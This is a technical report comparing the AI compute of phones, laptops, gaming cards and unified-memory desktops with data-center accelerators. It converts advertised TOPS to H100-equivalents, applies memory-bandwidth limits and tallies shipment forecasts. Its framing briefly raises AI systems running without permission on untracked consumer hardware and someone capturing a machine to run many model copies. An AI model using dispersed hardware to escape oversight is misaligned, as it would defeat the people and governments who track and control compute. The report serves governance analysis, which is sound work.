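# Growth of AI-capable consumer and edge hardware compared with data-center capacity

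## What AI-capable hardware is and how to put devices on one scale

AI-capable consumer and edge hardware means phones, laptops, desktops and gaming cards that can run neural networks on their own chips. Flagship phones and many new laptops contain a neural processor (NPU), a low-power block that does the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Some desktops have unified memory, a single pool of 100 GB or more that the central processor, graphics processor and neural processor all use directly. Gaming cards have had units for matrix arithmetic for several generations. Together these machines form a dispersed pool of compute outside data centers, which many people own and no single body controls or tracks. This report compares that pool with data-center accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as NVIDIA's H100 or Google's TPU.

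Governments can locate data centers, meter their power and cut off their chip supply, but they can't do the same for hundreds of millions of laptops. If capable AI can run on devices that nobody tracks, the total compute of those devices affects how far responsible actors outweigh AI systems running without permission. Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues (2025) argue in *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* that edge devices together offer compute comparable to the cloud, because there are billions of them and they are idle for about eight hours a day. But Epoch AI, a research group that estimates worldwide sales of AI chips, excludes consumer devices from its count and writes that collectively they "do not seem very significant". Neither group calculates the devices' total compute. Doing so requires a common scale for phones and data-center chips such as the H100,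 and for some devices the choice of scale changes the result by a factor of twenty.

### What running and training a model demand of a chip

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters, and instructions for combining them with a text. It produces its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip multiplies every parameter by an intermediate value and adds the product to a running total, which takes about two operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token. An H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for about 14,000 tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit. A single conversation on one H100 runs far slower than that because memory limits its speed.

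A model's parameters have to be in memory that the chip can read quickly, so memory capacity determines whether the model can run at all. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, 70 billion parameters take 140 GB. Quantization, or storing each parameter in fewer bits, reduces this to 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits, with some loss of quality as the number of bits falls.

The conversation also takes up memory. The chip stores intermediate results for every token it has already handled, called the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers. The chip stores two such sets, the keys and the values, at 2 bytes per number. Each token therefore needs about 0.33 MB, and a text of 100,000 tokens fills 33 GB, nearly as much as the 4-bit model. SemiAnalysis,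 a chip research firm, notes that long conversations strain even the stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of data-center accelerators. Operators must then move part of the cache to ordinary memory (DRAM) or solid-state drives.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory. It matters because the chip must read the parameters again for each new token. The fast storage on the chip is far too small to hold them. On NVIDIA's RTX 5090, the top gaming card of its generation, the largest on-chip cache holds about 100 MB, while the quantized model takes up 35 GB.

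Training a model takes more memory than running it. Besides each parameter, the machine must store a gradient, which records how to change the parameter, and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. Xue and colleagues put the total at 16 bytes per parameter. For a 70-billion-parameter model that is 1.12 TB, or 32 times what the same model needs when it is run in 4-bit form. The machine must also store the intermediate results for each batch. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens at a time, these take 731 GB out of a total of 791 GB. Splitting the work over many machines reduces the memory each one needs, but not the total.

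The two jobs also stress different parts of the chip. Matrix multiplication makes up more than 99% of the operations in training, and by Xue and colleagues' figures it involves 100 to 200 operations for each byte read, so the arithmetic units are the bottleneck. Updating the parameters at the end of a step involves only one or two operations per byte, so memory is the main bottleneck. Writing a reply for a single user is also limited by memory, because with 4-bit parameters the chip does about four operations for each byte it reads.

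### From advertised TOPS to H100-equivalents

Makers advertise arithmetic speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second. The figure means little unless you know how many bits each number has, because the same circuits can process more numbers per second when each has fewer bits. The product page for NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* gives "3352 AI TOPS" without a number format, but NVIDIA's technical paper on the chip family lists 3,352 as the rate for 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4) with sparsity.

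Sparsity lets a chip skip the zeros in models where a fixed share of the parameters are zero, which doubles its effective rate. Only models pruned to the required pattern benefit, so the dense rate, which assumes no zeros to skip, is the safer basis for comparison.

The usual unit for comparing devices is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database from which most public totals come, defines one H100e as the peak dense 8-bit speed of one NVIDIA H100. It uses each chip's highest 8-bit rating, whether floating-point (FP8) or integer (INT8).

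1. Start from the advertised 3,352 TOPS, in FP4 with sparsity.
2. Halve it for dense arithmetic: 1,676.
3. Halve it again for 8-bit numbers: 838. NVIDIA lists 838 as the card's dense rate for INT8, and also for FP8 in its faster mode.
4. Divide by the H100's dense 8-bit rate of 1,979. The result is 0.42 H100e.

The 1,979 is the dense figure for the H100's standard server version, called SXM. NVIDIA's datasheet lists 3,958 TOPS for it, which again assumes sparsity. A second version, which plugs into an ordinary expansion slot, is rated at 3,026 TOPS, or 1,513 dense, and the gaming card would score 0.55 against it. Epoch AI's conversions suggest that it uses the SXM version. It scores Cambricon's Siyuan 590, a Chinese accelerator rated at 512 TOPS, at 0.26 H100e, which matches 512 divided by 1,979.

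Someone who skips both halvings for the card but uses the dense figure for the H100 gets a ratio of 1.69 and wrongly concludes that a gaming card is faster than a data-center accelerator. Across millions of cards, this fourfold error would be much larger than any other uncertainty in the estimate.

A chip's speed can also depend on how precisely it adds. When it multiplies two 8-bit numbers, it adds the product to a running total, or accumulator, which it can keep in 16 or 32 bits. The 32-bit accumulator loses less to rounding over thousands of additions, but it halves the RTX 5090's speed. NVIDIA lists 838 trillion FP8 operations a second with 16-bit accumulation and 419 trillion with 32-bit. NVIDIA (2022) says the H100 supports both widths but gives only one FP8 rate. Measured against that rate, the RTX 5090 with 32-bit accumulation equals 0.21 H100e.

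The 0.42 ratio is the one to use alongside Epoch AI's totals, because Epoch AI's rule takes the highest 8-bit rating. For training, 0.21 is the better guess. The card's only rate for BF16, a common 16-bit training format, is with 32-bit accumulation, at 209.5 trillion dense operations a second. The H100's rate is about 990 trillion, which again gives a ratio of 0.21. A count of gaming cards should give both values.

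Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because it believes they are now widely used both for running models and for training at the major laboratories. It adds that the choice rarely matters, since halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed of every chip. Huawei has published no 8-bit speed for its Ascend 910C, so Epoch AI doubles the 16-bit speed.

The regularity fails at 4 bits, though. The RTX 5090 has circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, while NVIDIA's H100 datasheet lists nothing below 8 bits. On work that tolerates 4-bit precision, the RTX 5090 is rated at 1,676 trillion operations per second, or 0.85 times the H100's 8-bit rating of 1,979 trillion. An 8-bit scale hides this advantage of newer hardware, but 4-bit ratings still don't belong in an H100e total, because most of the chips in the total have none.

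Even a careful conversion gives only peak performance. NVIDIA calculates its rates at the card's boost clock, the speed a chip reaches under favorable conditions, and Epoch AI calls H100e an imperfect proxy that rests on paper specifications. H100e also doesn't account for the speed of the links between chips. NVIDIA connects H100s at 900 GB/s, whereas Xue and colleagues put typical upload speeds for edge devices at 5 to 10 MB/s, about a hundred thousand times slower. Five hundred gaming cards in separate homes add up to about 210 H100e, but nobody could use them like 210 H100s in a data center.

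### Counting the devices

An H100e total multiplies speed by a number of devices, and two different numbers are in circulation. Shipments are the devices sold in a period, such as a quarter or a year. The installed base is the number in use at a given time. The second follows from the first:

installed base at the end of a year = installed base at the start + shipments − retirements

Market-research firms mostly publish shipments, while the dispersed pool is an installed base, meaning the devices in use at a given time. Estimating the installed base from shipments requires knowing how long devices last. If a product sells 100 million units a year and each lasts four years, the installed base levels off at 400 million. Adding up ten years of sales would give one billion, which is 2.5 times the installed base.

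Retirements hardly matter for data-center accelerators, and Epoch AI does not subtract them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth had held throughout, chips more than four years old would make up under 3% of all the computing power ever sold. Phones and laptops sell in much steadier numbers, so old units make up a far larger share of the total, and ignoring retirements for them would be a serious error.

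The devices in use span several generations, so multiplying their number by the speed of the newest model overstates their combined computing capacity. NVIDIA's top gaming cards from three successive generations have dense INT8 rates of 285, 661 and 838 trillion operations a second. If owners held equal numbers of each, the average would be 594, and treating every card as the newest model would overstate the total by 41%.

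Epoch AI counts accelerators once they are delivered and ready to install, so its count includes some that have not yet been switched on. Phones in the installed base are already in use, but that does not make them available for AI work. A like-for-like comparison has to discount separately for availability.

### The bandwidth rule

How fast can a device write? For a single conversation there is a simple upper limit:

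tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so generating each token requires reading at least the whole model from memory. At 4 bits, a dense 70-billion-parameter model takes about 35 GB. The H100 reads 3,350 GB/s, so its limit is 3,350 ÷ 35, or about 96 tokens a second. A desktop with 273 GB/s is limited to 273 ÷ 35, or 7.8 tokens a second, a little faster than most people read. Actual speeds are lower because no chip reads its memory at the full rated speed all the time, but such estimates work well in practice. In *Transformer Inference Arithmetic*, kipply (2022) derived lower limits on response time from a few such principles and found that a very simple performance model fitted the measurements well.

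The RTX 5090 reads 1,792 GB/s, more than six times as much as the desktop, so by the rule it should reach 51 tokens a second. But the model does not fit in its 32 GB of memory. The owner could quantize further, to 3 bits, which shrinks the model to 26 GB but reduces quality somewhat, or keep the overflow in the PC's ordinary memory and have the card fetch it through the expansion slot for every token. NVIDIA lists the bandwidth of that link, PCI Express Gen 5, as 64 GB/s in each direction. Even if the card's memory held nothing but parameters, the remaining 3 GB would take 47 milliseconds to arrive, compared with 18 milliseconds to read the 32 GB on the card. Keeping less than a tenth of the model off the card would therefore lower the limit by 70%, to about 15 tokens a second.

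A long conversation slows every machine, because the chip reads the key-value cache along with the parameters for each token. With 100,000 tokens in Llama 3 70B's cache, the data read per token rises from 35 GB to about 68 GB. The H100's limit falls to 49 tokens a second and the desktop's to 4.

Mixture-of-experts models shift the balance in favor of the desktop. Such a model needs enough memory for all its parameters, but the chip reads only some of them for each token. For example, a model with 120 billion parameters that uses 6 billion per token occupies 60 GB in 4-bit form, and the chip reads 3 GB per token. The desktop can then generate at most 91 tokens a second, from a model considerably larger than the dense one it could barely run at reading pace. The gaming card cannot load this model either. This is the main reason to count desktops with large unified memory separately, even though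 their arithmetic is slow.

Server operators can also cut the bytes read per token by processing many users' requests together, which helps a home user much less. If a hundred people send requests at once, the chip can read the parameters once and generate the next token of all hundred replies. Ignoring the caches, an H100 running the dense 70-billion-parameter model would have to serve about 150 conversations at once before arithmetic, rather than bandwidth, set the limit. With a single user, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

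Benchmark results for a newer server system, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, show the trade-off between total output and speed per user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports the results, which were published by MLCommons, the industry's benchmarking body. With five simultaneous requests, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, about 60 times as many, but only about 32 for each user, a fifth of the earlier speed. Nine in ten users saw their first token within 0.2 seconds under the light load and within 9.2 seconds under the heavy one.

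A private machine running one assistant for one owner is at the light end of that range. Someone who captured the machine might run many copies of a model at once, which could use more of its arithmetic capacity if the memory had room for all the copies' caches.

### Five devices side by side

The table compares five devices on the three measures. The figures for the gaming card and the H100 come from NVIDIA. There are hundreds of phone and laptop models, so their rows give round working values for a class of device. An estimate for a particular model should use its maker's figures instead.

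| Device | Peak dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | In H100e | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Limit for a dense 70-billion-parameter model in 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | about 35 | 0.018 | 8–12 GB | about 68 GB/s | does not fit |
| Laptop with a 40-TOPS neural processor | 40 | 0.020 | 16–32 GB | about 137 GB/s | does not fit |
| Desktop with 128 GB of unified memory | about 250 | 0.13 | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 7.8 tokens/s |
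| RTX 5090 gaming card | 838 (419 with 32-bit accumulation) | 0.42 (0.21) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | does not fit |
| H100 (SXM) | 1,979 | 1 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 96 tokens/s |

The phone's 35 TOPS is the rate Apple announced for the iPhone 15 Pro in 2023, which is conservative for a 2026 flagship. Laptop makers normally quote the neural processor's speed in INT8, so the laptop's 40 TOPS needs no halving. Some also advertise a larger "platform" figure that adds in the graphics chip and the main processor, but this column excludes it because few programs keep all three busy at once. The desktop's speed comes from NVIDIA's DGX Spark, which has 128 GB of memory and an advertised 1,000 TOPS. That rating is again in FP4 with sparsity, so halving it once for each gives 250 TOPS.

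Memory bandwidth in GB/s is the width of the memory connection in bits times the data rate of each line in gigabits per second, divided by eight. For the RTX 5090, this gives 512 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 GB/s, which matches the figure NVIDIA lists. The desktop's 273 GB/s corresponds to a 256-bit connection at about 8.5 gigabits per second per line. Laptops commonly have half that width and phones a quarter, which gives 137 and 68 GB/s with memory of the same speed.

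A single number can't describe how these devices compare with an H100, and the desktop is the clearest example. It has 1.6 times an H100's memory, but only 0.13 times its 8-bit speed and 0.08 times its bandwidth. The gaming card's ratios are closer together, at 0.40 for memory, 0.42 for speed and 0.53 for bandwidth. The phone has a tenth of an H100's memory and about a fiftieth of its speed and bandwidth.

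Memory is best treated as a threshold, by counting the devices that can hold a given model. Adding up gigabytes across devices is misleading. Ten phones with 8 GB each have as much memory as an H100, yet none of the phones can load a 35 GB model. Programs also get less memory than the advertised capacity. Xue and colleagues put the usable amount at about 512 MB for an application on a phone, and at 10 GB or less for training on a laptop with 32 to 64 GB. If the phone figure held everywhere, it would rule out nearly every useful language model.

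Bandwidth suits questions about a single copy, such as how quickly an assistant answers on its owner's laptop or how fast an unauthorized system could work through a task on one machine. Dense 8-bit speed suits questions about total output, where a chip runs many requests together and each reading of the parameters serves all of them. Epoch AI also uses this measure for its data-center totals, so any comparison with them has to use it too. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from Epoch AI, put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100e. For training, 16-bit speed with 32-bit accumulation is a better measure, and the neural processor's rating is a poor guide to it. Xue and colleagues put phones at only 5 to 7 trillion floating-point operations a second, a fifth or less of the 35 TOPS in the table.

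There are usually signs that a measure was the wrong choice. One is a predicted speed that the memory could not support. Dividing the desktop's 250 trillion operations per second by the 140 billion needed for each token gives almost 1,800 tokens a second for the dense 70-billion-parameter model, about 230 times the bandwidth limit. Another sign is a sudden jump between generations. The RTX 5090's headline figure of 3,352 TOPS is two and a half times the 1,321 of its predecessor, the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* points out that much of that jump comes from a change of number format. Like for like, the gain is 27%. Over the same step, memory grew by a third and bandwidth by 78%. Extrapolating from the headline figures would make the pool appear to grow far faster than any of its useful properties.

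The choice of measure can also distort comparisons on the data-center side. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares accelerators by memory and communication between chips as well as by arithmetic. Using the resulting index, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Both figures are sound for their own purpose, but if the dispersed pool is measured in TOPS, its growth should be compared with the 2.6-fold figure. Using 4.6 would make the ratio of data-center to dispersed capacity appear 77% higher after one year, only because the two pools were measured on different scales.

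## Counting phones and laptops with neural processors

Phones and laptops far outnumber every other device in the dispersed pool. Estimating their compute requires knowing how many have a neural processor and how fast that processor is. Both figures are less certain than they look. The number of "AI PCs" sold in 2025 ranged from about 5 million to 107 million, depending on the definition. The advertised speed is for only one part of the processor, doing the work that suits it best.

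### Inside a neural processor

A neural processor pairs a matrix unit, which multiplies large blocks of low-precision numbers, with a vector unit, which does the rest of the network's arithmetic on long rows of numbers. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (Hao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this design in Hexagon, the neural processor in Qualcomm's Snapdragon phone chips. Huawei, AMD and Intel use the same arrangement. Hexagon's matrix unit multiplies pairs of 32-by-32 tiles of numbers and adds up the results. It accepts numbers of 4, 8 or 16 bits. Fewer bits mean smaller circuits and less data to move, which saves energy.

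A graphics processor runs thousands of threads, or streams of instructions, and each can branch and fetch data independently. Hexagon has only six to eight threads, and one instruction from a single thread operates on a whole block of numbers, so the chip uses little power on control. The whole phone drew less than 5 watts while a model with 1.5 billion parameters was generating text. Hexagon is less flexible, though, because data has to arrive in large, regular blocks, in an order that suits the hardware, and the vector unit has to handle anything irregular.

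On a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, Hao and colleagues measured 12 trillion 16-bit operations a second from the matrix unit and 0.033 trillion from one vector thread. Even with all four to six vector units busy, the matrix unit would be at least 60 times faster. The 12 trillion is a best case, because the test data was already in the chip's 8 MB of fast memory. If 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast, as it usually does, the phone would reach 24 trillion operations a second, or 0.012 H100e, about two-thirds of the 0.018 H100e calculated from a flagship phone's advertised speed.

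### Language models on three phones

When a phone's model writes a single reply, it processes one token at a time, so only one of the 32 rows in each tile holds useful numbers and 31/32 of the matrix unit's work is wasted. To use this capacity, Hao and colleagues had the model write several answers to the same question at once, while a second model picked the best. They tested Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on three OnePlus phones, each with a different generation of Snapdragon chip.

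On mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with several attempts beat the 3-billion-parameter model with one, and the 3-billion-parameter model with several attempts beat a 7-billion-parameter model with one. The smallest Qwen model also used less energy to write eight answers than the 3-billion-parameter model used to write one, at similar accuracy. The comparison may somewhat favor repeated attempts, because it measures the time spent writing, which appears to leave out the work of the model that scored the answers.

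A 4-bit model stays accurate only if each small group of parameters, typically 32, has its own scaling factor, but Hexagon's matrix unit can't apply separate factors to groups that small. Qualcomm's software uses one factor for a whole channel of parameters. With that method, Llama 3.2 1B solved 2.1% of the problems in a standard mathematics test, compared with 15.9% with finer scaling. Hao and colleagues kept the small groups and had the vector unit convert the parameters to 16 bits before each multiplication, so the vector unit, not the matrix unit, limited the speed. They then stored the parameters in the order the matrix unit requires and replaced some calculations with table lookups. This made multiplication 10 to 19 times faster than with a conventional layout, and on average only 27% slower than with no conversion.

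After that, the phone's main processor limited the speed. It handled the last step, scoring every word in the vocabulary, because Hexagon can't address enough memory to do so alongside the rest of the model. With 16 answers in progress, this step took about half the time or more. On the oldest phone, a 2 GB limit kept the 3-billion-parameter models from running. For a single reply, the phone's graphics processor was faster than its neural processor, so an owner running one assistant would gain little speed from the neural processor, even though it supplies nearly all the advertised TOPS.

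### What counts as an AI PC

Gartner (2024) counts any PC with an embedded neural processor, however slow, and includes Macs. IDC (2024) also requires a neural processor, so it leaves out PCs that run AI only on a graphics chip. It sorts the rest by speed: below 40 TOPS, 40 to 60, and above 60. A gaming desktop with a powerful graphics card may therefore not count as an AI PC, while an office laptop with a slow neural processor does.

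Microsoft's stricter Copilot+ label requires a neural processor of at least 40 TOPS, 16 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage (Windows Latest, 2026). Counterpoint Research's *AI Advanced PCs to Surpass Half of Global Shipments in 2026* (2025) divides laptops into three tiers: "AI basic" laptops handle entry-level tasks, "AI-advanced" ones run more demanding models, and "AI-capable" ones add a powerful graphics chip. Other firms use "AI-capable" more broadly, for any PC with a neural processor.

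Two more sources help show the spread. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Joins the Windows on Arm Ecosystem, Driving Arm-Based AI Notebook Penetration* (2026) covers only laptops. Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* gives IDC's count of Copilot+ PCs and a broader count from the research firm Omdia. The table converts each share to units, using 2025 totals of 251 million PCs, implied by Gartner's figures, and 180 million laptops, from TrendForce's *Global Notebook Shipments to Grow 2.2% in 2025* (2025).

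| What the firm counted | Share in 2025 | Approximate units in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI PCs, Omdia (third quarter) | 42.5% of PCs | 107 million |
| "AI-advanced" PCs, Counterpoint Research | 39% of PCs | 98 million |
| PCs with any neural processor, Gartner | 31% of PCs | 78 million |
| AI laptops, TrendForce | 19.3% of laptops | 35 million |
| Copilot+ PCs, IDC (first quarter) | 1.9% of PCs | 5 million |

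Definitions explain only part of this spread. Counterpoint Research's "AI-advanced" tier is a quarter larger than Gartner's category, although it should be smaller because Gartner counts every device with a neural processor. The firms evidently disagree about what was sold as well as how to classify it. The timing of the counts also matters, because the Copilot+ share was rising during the year.

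The most useful count for an H100e total separates fast neural processors from slow ones. IT Channel Oxygen's *How many AI PCs are actually being shipped?* (2025) gives such a breakdown for Europe, using data from the analyst firm CONTEXT. In September 2025, laptops with a neural processor made up 39–40% of laptop sales through distributors, but only 15% of those, or about 6% of all laptops sold, were Copilot+ machines. Futurum Group (2025) likewise found that the vast majority of AI PCs shipping that year fell short of the Copilot+ level. Gartner's count uses the loosest definition of an AI PC, so multiplying it by 40 TOPS applies a speed that most of those machines didn't have.

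### Why the PC forecasts slipped

Early forecasts were too high. In February 2024 Gartner (2024) expected AI PCs to make up 22% of that year's PC sales. By September it expected 17%, or 43.0 million, and it later put the figure at 15.6%, or 38.1 million. Canalys, which also counts any PC with dedicated AI circuits, put the share at 17%. More than half of those machines were Macs, which had come with neural processors since 2020, so the figure is weak evidence of new demand for AI.

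In September 2024, Gartner forecast 114.2 million AI PCs for 2025, or 43% of the market. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) cut this by a third, to 77.8 million, or 31%, and blamed tariffs and uncertain buyers who were putting off purchases. But delayed purchases should reduce sales of all PCs, and the total implied by the two forecasts fell only about 6%, from 266 million to 251 million. Most of the cut came from the lower AI PC share, which suggests that buyers were still buying PCs but choosing ones without a neural processor. This fits better with Futurum Group's explanation that most AI software ran in the cloud, so companies saw little reason to pay for a fast neural processor.

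Omdia's figure of 42.5% for the third quarter of 2025 is almost exactly what Gartner first predicted for the year, so whether the original forecast failed also depends on whose count is used.

In late 2025, Gartner forecast that AI PCs would have a 54.7% share in 2026, or 143.1 million units, while Omdia forecast 55% and Counterpoint Research 59%. Memory prices then rose sharply, and in February 2026 Gartner (2026) said AI PCs would not reach half the market until 2028 because they were becoming more expensive. It also expected PC shipments to fall by 10.4%, which would bring them from 251 million in 2025 to 225 million. A share below half would then mean fewer than about 112 million AI PCs in 2026, compared with 143 million in its earlier forecast. Even that may be too high, since *PC shipments fall to Q1 2023 levels* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Gartner's count of PC shipments was down 22.4%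 in the third quarter. TrendForce's June 2026 forecast is lower still, at 37.5% of laptops.

Some makers report much higher shares. Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026) puts AI PCs at nearly 60% of HP's shipments in the quarter to October 2026, up from about 25% in mid-2025. But HP's total shipments fell 29% from a year earlier, so for every 100 PCs it shipped then, it now ships 71, of which about 43 are AI PCs. TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) explains that makers are putting scarce memory into expensive machines, where they can recover its cost. This raises the AI share even if AI PC sales barely grow. Estimates of the pool should therefore start from unit counts, because a rising share of a shrinking market can exaggerate growth.

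### Phones

The phone forecasts have been more accurate. IDC's *Worldwide Generative AI Smartphone Shipments Forecast to Reach 70% of the Market* (2024) defines a generative-AI phone as one whose neural processor reaches at least 30 TOPS with 8-bit integers. IDC expected shipments of 234.2 million in 2024 and growth of 73.1% in 2025, which gives 405 million. Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 share at 36%, or about 450 million phones. That is 11% above IDC's forecast, although the two firms' definitions may differ. Gartner (2025) sets no minimum speed and requires only that the neural processor can run small language models.

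Growth rates for this market need checking. TelecomLead gives IDC's 2028 forecast as 912 million phones and the annual growth from 2024 to 2028 as 78.4%. But going from 234.2 million phones in 2024 to 912 million in 2028 requires annual growth of only 40%. The 78.4% rate fits if the calculation starts in 2023, when IDC's figures imply sales of about 50 million. Applying it to the 2024 figure would give 2.4 billion phones in 2028, about twice the whole industry's annual sales.

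Counterpoint Research expects generative-AI phones to make up 45% of a market of 1.08 billion phones in 2026, or 486 million. Their share rises by a quarter, but their number rises by only 8% because total sales are falling. Nearly all phones with a wholesale price above $400 now count as generative-AI phones. Counterpoint says memory will largely determine how quickly generative AI spreads to cheaper phones.

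Memory also limits which models the phones can run, since even flagships typically have only 8 to 12 GB. In Hao and colleagues' tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 1.3 GB and a 3-billion-parameter model about 2.4 GB, mostly in 4-bit form and with room for a conversation of 4,096 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model would need at least 3.5 GB for its parameters, nearly half the memory of an 8 GB phone. Having more phones therefore allows more copies of a small model to run, but doesn't allow any of the phones to run a large one.

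Phones of this kind first appeared in late 2023, so few have been retired, and total sales to date are close to the installed base. Counterpoint Research's *Global GenAI Smartphone Cumulative Shipments Surpass 500 Million* put the total above 500 million in the third quarter of 2025 and projected more than 1 billion a year later. By that projection, the installed base roughly doubled in a year when annual sales barely grew. That growth rate can't last, because another 500 million sales in the following year would expand the base by at most 50%, and retirements will start to reduce it.

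### How much faster each device gets

New models also get faster, but Apple's ratings for its phones probably overstate how quickly. Apple rated the neural processor in its 2020 iPhones at 11 trillion operations a second. The rating rose to 15.8 trillion in 2021 and 17 trillion in 2022, then doubled to 35 trillion in 2023 and stayed there in 2024. That is an average increase of 34% a year from 2020 to 2024. The doubling in 2023 probably came mostly from Apple quoting the rate for 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. If so, the comparable figure for 2024 is about 17.5 trillion, and growth averaged only 12% a year.

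Laptops show a different pattern, with one large jump followed by smaller steps. Hao and colleagues note that AMD's neural processors went from 16 to 50 TOPS between two successive laptop chips, a 3.1-fold increase. The faster chip came out in 2024, the year Microsoft introduced its 40-TOPS requirement, which gave makers a strong reason to reach that speed. A jump that large is unlikely to happen every generation. AllMind AI's *Copilot+ laptops arrived in force at CES 2026* lists 60 TOPS for AMD's 2026 chips and 80 for Qualcomm's.

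| Neural processor | Change in rated speed (trillion operations/s) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, as advertised | 11 to 35, 2020–2024 | 34% |
| iPhone, if the 2023 doubling was a format change | 11 to 17.5, 2020–2024 | 12% |
| AMD laptop chips | 50 to 60, 2024–2026 | 10% |
| Qualcomm laptop chips | 45 to 80, 2024–2026 | 33% |

These rates suggest a working value of about 20% a year for new top models, with a range of 10% to 33%. The average phone or laptop can improve faster for a few years while fast processors spread to cheaper models. Gartner expects this to happen in phones, with neural processors above 40 TOPS becoming standard by 2027, according to New Kerala's *Global end-user spending on GenAI smartphones to reach $298.2 billion*. The iPhone already reached 35 TOPS in 2023, so most of the change would come from ordinary phones catching up.

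Total compute grows with both the number of devices and their speed. With 8% more generative-AI phones in 2026, each 20% faster, the compute in a year's new phones rises by about 29%. Once nearly every phone and laptop has a neural processor, growth comes only from faster chips and larger total sales.

### The total on paper

A simple calculation for PCs starts from Gartner's August 2025 forecast for 2026:

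143.1 million PCs × 40 TOPS ÷ 1,979 TOPS per H100 = 2.9 million H100e

This is a peak figure for one year's sales. The 143.1 million comes from an outdated forecast and includes desktops as well as laptops. Gartner's later ceiling of about 112 million lowers the result to 2.3 million H100e. Applying TrendForce's 37.5% to 180 million laptops gives 68 million machines and 1.4 million H100e. The 40 TOPS is a rough average, since the newest chips reach 50 to 80 and many cheaper ones stay well below 40.

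The installed base includes AI PCs from earlier years, which had slower neural processors. Makers sold about 137 million AI PCs from 2023 to 2025, according to Gartner's figures. If 15% of them had 45 TOPS, in line with the European mix, and the rest had 16 TOPS, like AMD's older chip, they averaged about 20 TOPS and totaled 1.4 million H100e. Adding 90 million PCs in 2026, midway between the two estimates above, at 40 TOPS each would bring the total to about 3.2 million H100e. Macs sold before 2023 would add only a little, because their neural processors are slower.

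Phones add up to far more. At 35 TOPS each:

- the 486 million generative-AI phones expected to sell in 2026 come to 8.6 million H100e
- the roughly 1 billion sold since late 2023 come to 17.7 million H100e

At 24 trillion operations a second each, the figure derived from Hao and colleagues' measurement, the billion phones have about 12 million H100e of peak compute. By either estimate, phones have several times as much peak compute as AI PCs, mainly because there are more than four times as many phones. Their peak total is similar to Epoch AI's estimate of 15 million H100e for the world's stock of data-center chips, though that stock has grown quickly since. This supports Xue and colleagues' claim that edge devices rival the cloud in raw compute. But the phones could not necessarily do the same work, because nearly all of their compute is in matrix units that are mostly idle when a phone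 writes a single reply, and each phone has room only for a small model.

### Do buyers and software use these processors?

Most of the evidence suggests that people acquire neural processors incidentally when they buy new devices. Omdia analyst Kieren Jessop told Engadget that manufacturers' product plans were driving adoption more than customer demand for AI. Copilot+ PCs, which are marketed on their AI features, sold slowly. Microsoft said they made up 15% of premium PCs sold in the 2024 holiday season, but that figure excludes cheaper PCs. Counterpoint Research found in June 2026 that generative AI had yet to give consumers a compelling reason to upgrade their phones. Its leading use was help with writing.

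Software also makes limited use of the hardware. Engadget reports that when Microsoft set out in 2025 to make every Windows 11 computer an AI PC, the main new features ran in the cloud, and only one of the additions needed a neural processor. According to AllMind AI, Microsoft has since replaced its software for neural processors with a system that also runs models on the graphics chip and main processor. This lets AI programs use more of a PC's compute but gives developers less reason to write for the neural processor. None of these sources measures how many hours a day the processors are in use, which an estimate of active compute would need.

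In a sign of change, HP's executives said in November 2026 that customers who want to run AI locally were becoming a bigger source of growth (Alspach, 2026, *HP's AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*). HP has an interest in saying so, and shifting scarce memory to expensive models could produce some of the same sales figures. Buyers who want local AI also may not be looking for a neural processor. Microsoft's most powerful AI laptop, the Surface Laptop Ultra, doesn't carry the Copilot+ label, and Windows Latest thinks the omission is deliberate. Microsoft promotes the laptop's NVIDIA RTX Spark platform instead, which runs models on a graphics processor with up to 128 GB of unified memory.

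## Counting desktops and laptops with large unified memory

The Surface Laptop Ultra belongs to a small class of machines that can hold models far too big for any phone, ordinary laptop or gaming card. Makers don't publish sales figures for these machines, but indirect bounds suggest there are about 1.3 million in late 2026. The true number could plausibly be half that or nearly three times as many.

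### One pool of memory instead of two

A PC with a gaming card has ordinary DRAM for the main processor and separate, faster memory on the card. The PC has to copy a model across the expansion slot before the card can run it at full speed. In a unified-memory machine, the main processor and the graphics processor read the same memory, so the model doesn't need to be copied from one memory to another. The model can fill whatever space the operating system and other programs leave free.

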